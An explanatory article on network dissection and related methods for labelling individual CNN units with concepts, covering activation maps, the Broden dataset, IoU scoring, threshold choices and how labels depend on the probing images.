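# Network dissection and related methods for labelling what single CNN units detect

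## Convolutional units and what it means to label one

Network dissection is a method for labelling the internal units of an image-recognition network with words. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the places in a picture where a unit responds with the places that people had marked as "car", "leg" or "wood", and named the unit after the concept that fitted best. The method applies to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which were the standard tool for image recognition when it appeared. Most of the founding work on it and its close relatives dates from 2013 to 2020. The motive was to understand how a trained CNN reaches an answer, which is hard to learn from its accuracy or from the millions of numbers it consists of, none of them written by hand.

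### From image to activation maps

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts. At each stop the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The outcome is a single number, large where the image patch matches the pattern in the weights. The numbers from all the stops, laid out in their original arrangement, form a new and usually coarser grid, the activation map:

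$$A_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\;x(c,\;si+u,\;sj+v)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $c$ runs over its channels (three colours in the first layer), and $u$ and $v$ run over the cells of the filter. The learned weights of filter $k$ are $w_k$, $b_k$ is a learned constant, and $s$ is the stride, the number of cells the filter moves at each step.

Each filter produces one activation map. A unit is that output channel together with the filter that produces it, and a single cell of the map is an activation position. A unit has no fixed place in the image, because the filter applies the same weights at every position and the map records where the input matches them. Writers also call a unit a channel, a filter or a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition than network dissection needs, counting any single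 number computed from the input as a unit, including weighted mixtures of channels.

For example, the first layer of the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applies 96 filters to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter is 7 by 7 pixels and three colours deep, so it has 147 weights. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 cells. The second layer takes those 96 maps as its input, just as the first took the three colours. Fully connected layers follow the five convolutional layers. They drop the grid arrangement and combine all the values into a probability for each class.

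The receptive field of an activation position is the region of the original image that can affect its value. In the first layer, it is the area the filter covers. It grows in higher layers because each position takes input from several positions in the layer below. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in most of the early studies, starts with filters 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time. A pooled value draws on a 3 × 3 block of positions, so its receptive field is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. The same calculation gives 195 pixels at the last pooling layer, nearly the whole width of the image.

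That figure is an upper limit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of the field actually affects a unit's activation. They pasted a small random patch over an image at about 5,000 positions, recorded how much each placement changed the activation, and averaged the results over the images that activated the unit most. For their AlexNet-type network, trained to recognise scenes, the sizes were as follows.

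| Stage | Units | Activation map | Calculated receptive field (pixels across) | Measured receptive field (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, pooled | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Layer 2, pooled | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Layer 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Layer 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Layer 5, pooled | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

Deep units can respond to larger patterns because they receive input from a wider area of the image. They can also respond to more complex patterns because their filters take a weighted sum of the maps from the layer below rather than of raw pixels. Where those maps mark edges, a filter can respond to an arrangement of edges, and a filter in the next layer can respond to an arrangement of those arrangements. Zeiler and Fergus saw roughly this progression. Units in their second layer responded to corners and to junctions of edge and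 colour, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses.

### Three claims in one label

The hypothetical label "unit 79 detects cars" can mean that showing the network a car raises the unit's activation, that little else activates the unit, or that the network uses the unit to recognise cars. These meanings are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

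Checking that a unit fires on cars requires a collection of car images, including dull and half-hidden cars, and a count of how many push its activation over some threshold. Checking that it fires on little else requires a wide variety of images without cars, since anything could cause a false alarm. Both counts concern what Oikarinen and colleagues call input-based explanation, an account of which inputs raise a unit's activation and which do not. They don't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise cars. Testing that requires intervening on the network, for instance by switching the unit off (ablation), and seeing whether car recognition suffers.

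Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a good example of the readings differing. One neuron in a fully connected layer of AlexNet looked like a Monarch butterfly detector, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarchs. But those 59 were only about 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarch images in the test set, and 72 Monarch images produced an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99 per cent of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch.

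That last number sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up only about one in 580 of the images, so even a modest false-alarm rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than hits. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report that one unit in a scene classifier tells aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections. The butterfly neuron scores about 91 per cent on that scale. The two teams' measurements are compatible, but Bau, Zhu and colleagues call their unit an aeroplane detector, while Gale and colleagues deny that their higher-scoring neuron is a detector of anything. They disagree about how many false alarms a "detector" may have when its object is rare, which Gale and colleagues concede is ultimately a matter of terminology.

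Whatever threshold is used to label a unit, the label doesn't show how much the network relies on that unit to classify images. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded what changed. The strongest activation map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A unit's selectivity is also an unreliable guide to its importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class harmed overall accuracy no more than removing others.

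### Looking at the patches that excite a unit

Before researchers automated the labelling, they usually ran a large set of images through the network and inspected the ones that activated a unit most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest responses for each unit they displayed, along with a reconstruction of the structure inside each patch that had driven the response. They obtained these reconstructions by running the network's operations approximately in reverse. For one fifth-layer unit, the nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions pointed to the grass in the background. Someone who looked only at the foreground objects would have mislabelled that unit or found no label for it.

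Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about what individual units detect. They trained one network on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories and compared it with a network of the same design trained on 1,000 object categories. For each unit, crowdsourced workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the region responsible. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers planted three images that did not belong to catch careless workers. They defined a unit's precision as the share of images that fitted the theme, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent.

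Although the scene network was trained with scene labels such as "bedroom" and never object labels such as "bed", 141 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer seemed to detect objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This fits the idea that the network acquires object units because they help with its task, but a correlation across kinds of object doesn't test whether any single unit helps. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the other 115 units might reflect incomplete learning or a code made of textures and parts.

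In the 60-image design, raters see only images on which the unit fires, so they cannot notice images that fit the label but do not activate the unit. Adding more workers would not fix this. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit every image that activates the unit, so raters cannot tell from the top images that "animal" is wrong.

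Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, started from object parts and looked for units that detect them. They used a dataset in which people had outlined 105 kinds of part, such as wheels, legs and cow heads, and tested an AlexNet trained to detect objects. They made the test easier for the network by showing it only the cropped object, using images from its own training set, adjusting each response to the typical size and position of the part, and letting a search procedure pick the best group of units for each part. They scored each group by average precision, which rises when the strongest responses land on the part and falls with misses and false alarms. Even with this help, 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30 out of 100. When they ignored false alarms and counted the parts for which the units found more than half the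 instances, the number rose to 71, because many units that respond to a part also respond to other things.

The team also asked how many units respond to any part at all. Two expert annotators looked at the top ten images for each pairing of 256 units with 16 object classes, and accepted a concept if it applied to at least seven of the ten. For a given class, about 7 per cent of the units (18) matched a part, a further 13 per cent or so matched a background, a colour or something else nameable, and the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify. One unit fired on wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, an early example of what researchers now call a polysemantic unit.

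Even this stricter protocol overstated how many parts the network detects. By human judgement, 59 of the listed parts emerged, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attributed the difference to the use of only ten images, because a few strong responses can look systematic even when a unit's behaviour over the whole dataset is not. They suspected that earlier claims about part detectors arose in the same way. To find out which units the network relied on, they set each one to zero in turn and recorded the drop in the class score. On average, only nine of the 256 units mattered for a given class, and 40 per cent of those matched a part, a much higher share than among the other units.

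### Why hand inspection was not enough

The labour these studies took was part of the case for automatic labelling. The study of object parts needed 4,096 judgements (256 units times 16 classes) for one layer of one small network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) say in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that human evaluation does not scale to networks such as ResNet, a much deeper design that was then replacing AlexNet.

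The judgements were also subjective. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of the field, calls this a major limitation of visualisation and adds that the person inspecting the images usually designed the method. Somebody has to interpret a picture of what excites a unit, and people interpret pictures differently. The two experts in the part study, choosing between five possible answers, agreed 79 per cent of the time.

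Perhaps the worst problem is that results from different studies cannot be compared directly. About 60 per cent of units passed in the scene study and 7 per cent in the part study, but the crowd workers in the first could name anything from "blue" to "kitchen", while the experts' figure in the second covers only parts of one object class at a time. The two figures therefore do not show which network is easier to interpret. Free wording also makes counting harder within a single study. Zhou and colleagues had to match the workers' phrases by hand to the categories of an existing dataset before they could count buildings and lamps. Bau and colleagues proposed replacing these procedures with a fixed list of concepts and one overlap score, intersection over union, which a computer can calculate in the same way for every unit of every network.

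The gain in speed and comparability depends on two assumptions: that the list of concepts is adequate, and that each unit matches one concept. A unit that responds to the corner of a room can't be given that label if "corner of a room" isn't on the list, and a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will score badly on "chair". Bau and colleagues deliberately assumed that one unit matches one concept because they wanted to measure how far a network represents concepts separately, though they expected that some concepts would match only a combination of units.

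## The human-labelled images behind the labels

Network dissection uses photographs in which people have outlined and named things such as cars, legs and wooden surfaces. It does not require anyone to inspect a unit's strongest image patches, but it can only label a unit with a name those people used, and the choice of photographs affects which name the unit gets.

### Assembling Broden

Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections of annotated images so that they could compare units with concepts ranging from plain colours to whole scenes. The result, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), holds about 63,000 images. ADE20K supplied scenes, objects and object parts, while Pascal-Context added more objects and Pascal-Part added more parts. OpenSurfaces supplied materials such as metal, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures.

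The collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged the labels so that each class matched an English word. They joined synonyms, except for 29 that were too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". A black pixel that Pascal-Part assigns to "left front cat leg" therefore has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". Merging gives each word more examples but loses detail. If a unit fires only on the front legs of cats, scoring it on "leg" counts every hind leg in the dataset as a miss. Bau and colleagues also left out any label with fewer than ten example images.

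A program, rather than human annotators, labelled the colours. It gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names, following earlier research on how people name colours. Almost every photograph contains a few pixels of almost every colour, so each colour appears on average in more than nine out of ten images.

| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Source | Example | What a label covers |
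|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE20K | street | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | flower | marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | headboard | marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | metal | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures | swirly | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | computed | pink | marked pixels |

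The classes in this table add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues' longer account of the method prints the same figures with a total of 1,197. Bau and colleagues also scored each unit against 1,197 concepts. Neither account explains the difference. Perhaps a word that names both an object and a part counts twice in the table and once in the total.

How the images were labelled, shown in the last column, affects what a unit's label can mean. An outline around a flower lets researchers check that a unit fires on the flower itself and not just somewhere in the picture. A scene or texture label covers every pixel of its image, so for "street" a response to the sky counts as much as a response to the road. Scene labels also have few examples, 38 images on average and as few as ten for some, so a handful of unusual photographs could change a unit's score.

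Parts require the most outlining, because someone who has outlined a cat still has to outline its head, legs and tail, and most objects have several parts worth naming. Bau and colleagues give no labelling costs, but only two of their five sources include parts, and Broden has 234 kinds of part against 584 kinds of object. Although this list of parts is fairly short, Broden has more images per class for parts than for objects.

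### When the right word is missing

If a unit responds to something outside Broden's list of concepts, it gets the best-matching label on the list, or no label if the overlap is too small. MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues developed the method, has published results for one layer of 256 units. Ninety-nine of them reached an IoU of 0.04, the cut-off for calling a unit a detector, and these covered 61 concepts, with six units for "tree" and five for "grass". The other 157 scored too low to get a label. A low score could mean that a unit responds to nothing people have a name for, to several things at once, or to one nameable thing that nobody outlined in the images.

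One unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, matches "airplane" fairly well, but Bau and colleagues note that it fires on white ellipsoids as well as jets. Annotators had not labelled white ellipsoids, so "airplane" was the closest label available.

Bau and colleagues also compared their labels with ones people had written for an AlexNet trained on scenes. A person labelled one fourth-layer unit "horizontal lines", while network dissection labelled it "crosswalk". A crosswalk is a set of parallel stripes, so the label fits the pattern, but someone who saw just that label would expect the unit to respond only when a road is present.

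People labelled another fourth-layer unit "windows", while the method labelled it "chequered". A missing label can't explain the difference this time, because ADE20K has a class for window panes. A wall of windows looks rather like a chequerboard, and the chequered textures overlapped better with the unit's responses. To find out which label is more accurate, one would have to test the unit on chequered things that are not windows and on windows that do not form a grid.

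Gaps in Broden's list of labels matter most in the early layers. Bau and colleagues took the first-layer units that people had been able to interpret and asked crowd workers whether a given label described most of a unit's strongest patches. The workers accepted 37 per cent of the labels from network dissection and 82 per cent of those written by people. Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of these units well. The difference was smaller in the fifth layer, at 71 against 91 per cent. Units there respond more often to objects, and Broden has hundreds of object labels.

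### Masks from a segmentation network

In 2020 Bau and colleagues revised the method so that people no longer need to label the probing images. A segmentation network now produces the masks by assigning concepts to the pixels of any image. That network was trained on ADE20K, a dataset in which people drew the outlines. A fixed rule still converts pixel values into colour names.

The change let the researchers probe networks with any images they chose. They examined a scene classifier trained on Places365 with photographs from that collection's validation set, which had not been used in training. They could also examine networks that generate pictures of kitchens and churches, even though no one could have annotated those pictures before the networks produced them.

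The segmentation network is a less accurate reference than human labels. Measured against human masks, its mean IoU was 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. Every class counts equally in these averages, so poor results on rare objects can lower them considerably, but they still leave room for many errors. A unit that correctly fires on an aeroplane loses credit if the segmentation network misses the aeroplane. The unit can also gain credit for firing on a white roof if the segmentation network labels the roof as an aeroplane. These errors do not affect the 85.6 per cent accuracy reported for the aeroplane unit in the same study, because Bau and colleagues measured it using ImageNet photographs and ImageNet's class labels.

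The vocabulary also changed. The 2020 paper gives a total of 1,825 concepts, though the categories it lists (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours) add up to 1,823. Most of the parts are halves of objects. To find more units that specialise in parts, Bau and colleagues drew a box around each object and treated its top, bottom, left and right halves as four further part classes. Four halves for each of 335 objects make 1,340, which leaves 112 parts with names of their own, fewer than half as many as in Broden. The first version had excluded "top" and "left", but the 2020 version uses them for halves of a box, which nobody had to outline by hand.

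Scenes and textures are missing from the new list, so the revised method could not label a unit "chequered", however well the label fitted. Human labels still determine what the method can find, but they now enter earlier, when the segmentation network is trained. That network can label a million new photographs, but only with categories, such as wheels, that were labelled in its training data.

### Different pictures, different labels

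Even with a good word list, a unit's label depends on the photographs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, took a single scene classifier and ran network dissection on it twice, first with the 19,733 ADE20K images in Broden and then with its 10,103 Pascal images. The network stayed the same throughout. They compared 123 units that passed the 0.04 cut-off on both occasions, and found that 60 had received very different labels. (Their appendix, which lists all 123, puts the number at 69. Deciding whether two words are "very different" involves some judgement.)

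| Unit | Label from ADE20K (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Of the five units, only 9 and 318 kept roughly the same meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the mix of images is responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20K images. The same scene can also look different in the two collections. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

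A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could also produce these results, with each dataset revealing only one of the two responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues largely ruled this out because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. That check is weaker than it seems. IoU falls when a concept is rare, because false alarms then outweigh the hits, as they did for the Monarch neuron. A unit that responded equally to dogs and to some common piece of furniture would score poorly for dogs in ADE20K just because the dataset has so few of them. For the same reason, comparing a unit's two scores isn't a safe way to choose between its labels.

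The choice of dataset also affects concept vectors, which represent a concept by a list of weights over all the units in a layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed these vectors separately for each of the two datasets. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated, although each vector predicted its concept well on its own dataset.

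They advise choosing probing images that resemble the network's training images. To measure the mismatch, they removed the classifier's final layer and trained a new one on the probing images to reproduce the original predictions. The new predictions matched the originals on 75.7 per cent of images with ADE20K, 63.7 per cent with Pascal, and 89.3 per cent for a bird classifier whose probing and training images came from the same collection. But few large image collections have concept labels, so researchers mostly use Broden or the bird dataset. The 2020 version of network dissection avoids part of this problem because it can use any photographs, although a segmentation network trained on ADE20K may do worse on pictures unlike those in ADE20K.

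Ramaswamy and colleagues also worried that the concepts themselves might be hard to learn. They trained simple classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network to recognise each Broden concept, and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts, compared with 37.5 per cent for the scene classes of Places365. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom", which is a problem for any account in which a network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. People also had more trouble with longer lists of concepts. Participants found 71.7 per cent of the concepts present in a picture when choosing from a list of 8, and 56.8 per cent when choosing from 32.

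A unit's label can change even when the probing images look the same to the eye. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added slight random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. This changed the labels of up to 28 per cent of the units in the deeper layers of a scene classifier. The noise must have shifted the units' activations, and so their overlap with the concepts. Units whose two best concepts have nearly equal scores are presumably the most likely to change labels. The researchers also found that deliberate tampering changed many more labels than random noise did. They point out that this is a danger for an auditor who is looking for, say, units that respond to skin colour and has to use probing images supplied by the network's developer.

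### Labels from lists of objects

Concept induction requires human annotations of which objects an image contains, but not of where they are. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to 64 neurons in a dense (fully connected) layer, which have no activation maps to compare with a mask. For each neuron, they collected the images that produced at least 80 per cent of its highest observed activation and those that produced at most 20 per cent. A program then looked up the annotated objects in a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia and searched for a description that was true of the first group and false of the second. A description's score is the share of images it puts in the correct group.

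Sen Sarma and colleagues tested each candidate label by searching Google Images for it. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the pictures they tested activated the neuron. Using annotated photographs from SUN2012, a large scene dataset, they confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. An earlier study using ADE20K had confirmed 19.

On a separate set of search results, 29 of the 32 neurons also responded significantly more strongly to their own concept than to pictures found with other labels. The neurons for "cars", "plant" and "field" did not. The "cars" neuron had passed the first test because it fires on cars, but its average activation was 1.66 for pictures of cars and 1.59 for pictures of other things.

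The labels also reflect the narrow range of images. Sen Sarma and colleagues used only the ten largest scene categories in SUN2012, one of which is snowy mountains, and six of the 32 confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy mountain". These neurons may just encode a class the network was trained to predict.

Sen Sarma and colleagues reasonably take the result as evidence that the method also works on a new dataset. The rise from 19 to 32 could come from the network, the images or both, because the two studies also used different networks. The ADE20K study examined a ResNet50V2 and the SUN2012 study an InceptionV3, each chosen because it was the most accurate network on its dataset. Separating the two effects would require labelling one network with both datasets, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

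## How a unit is scored against a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) score each unit by how well it outlines a concept in photographs. They turn the unit's activation map into a mask, compare it with the concept's mask, and repeat this for all 1,197 concepts in Broden. The procedure is fast because it requires no training. Their released code takes about 40 minutes to label the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

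### From activation map to mask

The program first runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer each map has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, so 63,000 images give about 10.6 million values for one unit. Bau and colleagues then look for a threshold $T_k$ that only the highest 0.5 per cent of these values exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

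Here $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ at any position in any image. About 53,000 cells pass the threshold, an average of fewer than one per image, but they are unevenly spread. For a unit that responds to cars, a dozen cells might pass in a photograph of a street and none in a photograph of a bedroom.

Each unit gets its own threshold because activations differ in scale from unit to unit. A shared threshold could make a unit that rarely exceeds 3 look inactive and one that often reaches 50 look active everywhere. With separate thresholds, multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten doesn't change where it counts as active. The drawback is that every unit counts as active at 0.5 per cent of positions, however common or rare the thing it responds to.

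A 13 × 13 map is much coarser than a mask of the image, so the program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. Each point in the enlarged map $S_k$ takes a weighted average of the four nearest cells, and closer cells weigh more. For a point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from column $j$ to the next column and a fraction $\beta$ of the way from row $i$ to the next row,

$$S_k=(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)A_k(i,j)+(1-\beta)\,\alpha\, A_k(i,j{+}1)+\beta(1-\alpha)A_k(i{+}1,j)+\beta\,\alpha\, A_k(i{+}1,j{+}1)$$

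To enlarge a unit's activation map, the program places each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field and interpolates between them. A point halfway between a cell of 2 and a neighbour of 6 in the same row gets the value 4. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit may respond to something off-centre in its receptive field, which would leave the enlarged map a few pixels out of place.

Enlarging the map adds no detail. Neighbouring cells in this layer stand for points 16 pixels apart in the image, so the enlarged map can't follow a thin shape such as a table leg. The program then forms the unit's mask, $M_k$, from every pixel where $S_k$ is at least the threshold $T_k$. The mask records only whether each pixel reached the threshold.

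### Measuring the overlap

The score compares the unit's mask with $L_c$, the concept mask, over many images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels that both masks cover, and the denominator is the number that at least one covers. An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap.

The program adds up the pixels from all the images before it divides. One car that fills 10,000 pixels therefore counts as much as a hundred distant cars of 100 pixels each. Images without a car add nothing to the numerator, but every active pixel in them adds to the denominator and lowers the score.

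Bau and colleagues score a concept only on images that have at least one label from the same category, because Broden's source collections label different things. The furniture in its texture photographs, for example, isn't outlined. If one of them shows a chequered cloth over a chair and a unit fires on the chair, that correct response would count as a false alarm if the image were included. They therefore score "chair" on every image with a labelled object of any kind, including images without chairs, and "chequered" only on images with a labelled texture.

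A unit's scores in different categories come from different photographs. For example, people had called one unit "windows", but network dissection labelled it "chequered". Its score for window panes came from photographs with labelled objects, and its score for "chequered" came from a separate collection of textures. The higher score decided the label, even though the two labels had not been tested on the same set of images.

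If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of that concept. Several concepts can exceed this threshold for one unit, since a pixel may carry several labels, so Bau and colleagues label the unit with the highest-scoring concept. To compare layers or networks, they count the distinct concepts assigned to units, which they call the number of unique detectors.

### Why even a good match scores low

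Even the best units score well below the maximum of 1, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it seems. The best units that Bau and colleagues show on their project page score between 0.058 and 0.293. In MIT CSAIL's list of results for a layer of 256 units, *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, only 16 units reach 0.10, and the highest score is 0.19, for "car".

A worked example shows why. Suppose the scored images contain 100,000 pixels. The unit's mask covers 500 of them, the concept covers 4,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. Four-fifths of the unit's active pixels therefore lie on the concept. The union is 500 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,100 pixels, so

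$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{400}{4{,}100}\approx 0.098$$

The score is low because the unit marks only a tenth of the concept's area. Even if all 500 active pixels lay on the concept, the IoU would be 500/4,000, or 0.125. If the active pixels fell at random, about 20 would land on the concept, for an IoU of 20/4,480, or roughly 0.0045. The unit's score is therefore about 22 times the chance level and nearly 80 per cent of the maximum for 500 active pixels.

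There is a general ceiling of this kind. It does not come from Bau and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their formula. Let $m$ be the share of the scored pixels that the unit's mask covers and $p$ the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller mask, and the union can't be smaller than the larger mask. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU}\le\frac{\min(m,p)}{\max(m,p)}$$

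A unit reaches this ceiling only when the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one. If the unit's mask covers exactly 0.5 per cent of the scored pixels ($m = 0.005$), the ceiling for any larger concept is $0.005/p$, which falls to 0.04 when $p$ is 0.125. Such a unit therefore can't reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the scored pixels, however faithfully it responds to that concept.

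The same assumption gives the proportion of a unit's active pixels, $q$, that must lie on a concept for the unit to pass. The overlap is $qm$ and the union is $m+p-qm$. Requiring their ratio to exceed 0.04 gives

$$q>\frac{0.04}{1.04}\left(1+\frac{p}{0.005}\right)$$

| Share of scored pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected by chance | Share of active pixels needed on the concept to pass 0.04 |
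|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 11.5% |
| 4% | 0.125 | 0.0045 | 34.6% |
| 8% | 0.063 | 0.0047 | 65.4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | cannot pass |

The fixed cut-off is strict for large concepts and lenient for small ones. A unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels even if more than nine-tenths of the unit's active area lies outside the concept. The overlap is still about 15 times what chance would give, so the label isn't arbitrary, but readers would probably expect more of a "horse detector" unit's active area to fall on horses.

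Very rare concepts can't pass either. If a concept covers less than 0.02 per cent of the scored pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5 per cent of them must be active mostly outside the concept, and its IoU stays below the 0.04 cut-off. Broden has about 30,000 images from the collections that supply its object labels, so 0.02 per cent equals six whole images. An object with only ten example images, the fewest that Broden allows, would have to fill 60 per cent of each one to reach the cut-off, so some of the rarer objects on Broden's list can probably never be matched to a unit.

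The upper limit on scores is low for colours. Broden's pixels are divided among eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9 per cent of them on average. A unit that fired only on such a colour would score at most 0.055. In MIT CSAIL's list, "red" is the only colour among the 102 detectors, with a score of 0.08. Another eight units have a colour as their best match but score no higher than 0.03, though some of them may respond to colour quite reliably.

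These limits are approximate because a unit's mask rarely covers exactly 0.5 per cent of the scored pixels. The threshold is set on the cells of the small map, and enlarging the map changes the proportion above it, because a lone cell barely above $T_k$ shrinks to a dot while one far above it spreads into its surroundings. Restricting the score to one category has a larger effect. A unit that fires mostly on repeated patterns might be active on 2 per cent of the pixels in texture photographs and on very few elsewhere, which would raise its highest possible score for common textures and lower it for large objects.

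### What the chosen settings change

Neural network theory does not dictate the values of 0.5 per cent and 0.04, or the use of a single label per unit. Zhou and colleagues tested the 0.5 per cent threshold by varying the share of positions that count as active from 0.25 to 4 per cent. With a share below 0.5 per cent, they found fewer objects. With a larger share, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. For example, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both match "brown" best when the threshold is loose. They conclude that a tight threshold brings out what is specific about a unit.

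That reading is reasonable, but some of the change comes from how the score is calculated. As a looser threshold expands the unit's mask from 0.5 to 4 per cent of the pixels, the highest possible score rises from 0.055 to 0.44 for a colour that covers one-eleventh of the pixels, and falls from 0.6 to 0.075 for an object that covers 0.3 per cent. Loosening the threshold would therefore favour "brown" over "horse" even if the regions where the unit responds weakly were no browner than those where it responds strongly. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real difference between strong and weak activations.

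The script *dissect_all.sh*, from later code for network dissection, builds a unit's mask from the top 1 per cent of activations instead of the top 0.5 per cent, but keeps the IoU cut-off at 0.04. Doubling the size of the mask doubles the size of the largest concept that can pass, from 12.5 to 25 per cent of the pixels. The same IoU score is therefore not equivalent under the two settings.

Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but does not change the networks' ranking. This supports their comparisons between designs, where the differences are often large. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 40 different object concepts in an AlexNet trained on scenes and 84 in a ResNet trained on the same task. A small change to the cut-off is unlikely to reverse a gap of that size.

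Even when the order of networks is stable, a small change in the cut-off can affect whether a unit keeps its label. Raising the cut-off by 0.005 would remove 12 of the 102 detectors in MIT CSAIL's list, and lowering it by 0.005 would add 16. Only a score difference of less than 0.01 separates the units for "lamp", "street" and "sky", just below the cut-off, from those for "waterfall" and "pool table", just above it.

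The released code saves the best concept in each category for every unit, so a unit can have an object, a texture and a colour on record, each with its own IoU. A sample script in the code counts the unit as a detector in every category where its IoU passes 0.04. The published lists show only the top label for each unit, so readers can't tell whether a second concept scored almost as high.

Bau and colleagues count distinct concepts because a layer can have many detectors for the same thing. MIT CSAIL lists 88 of 256 units as covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04, including ten units for "grass" and at least nine for "sky". Counting units instead of concepts can reverse a comparison. A ResNet trained on ImageNet had more object detectors than the one trained on scenes (858 against 774) but covered fewer object concepts (75 against 84).

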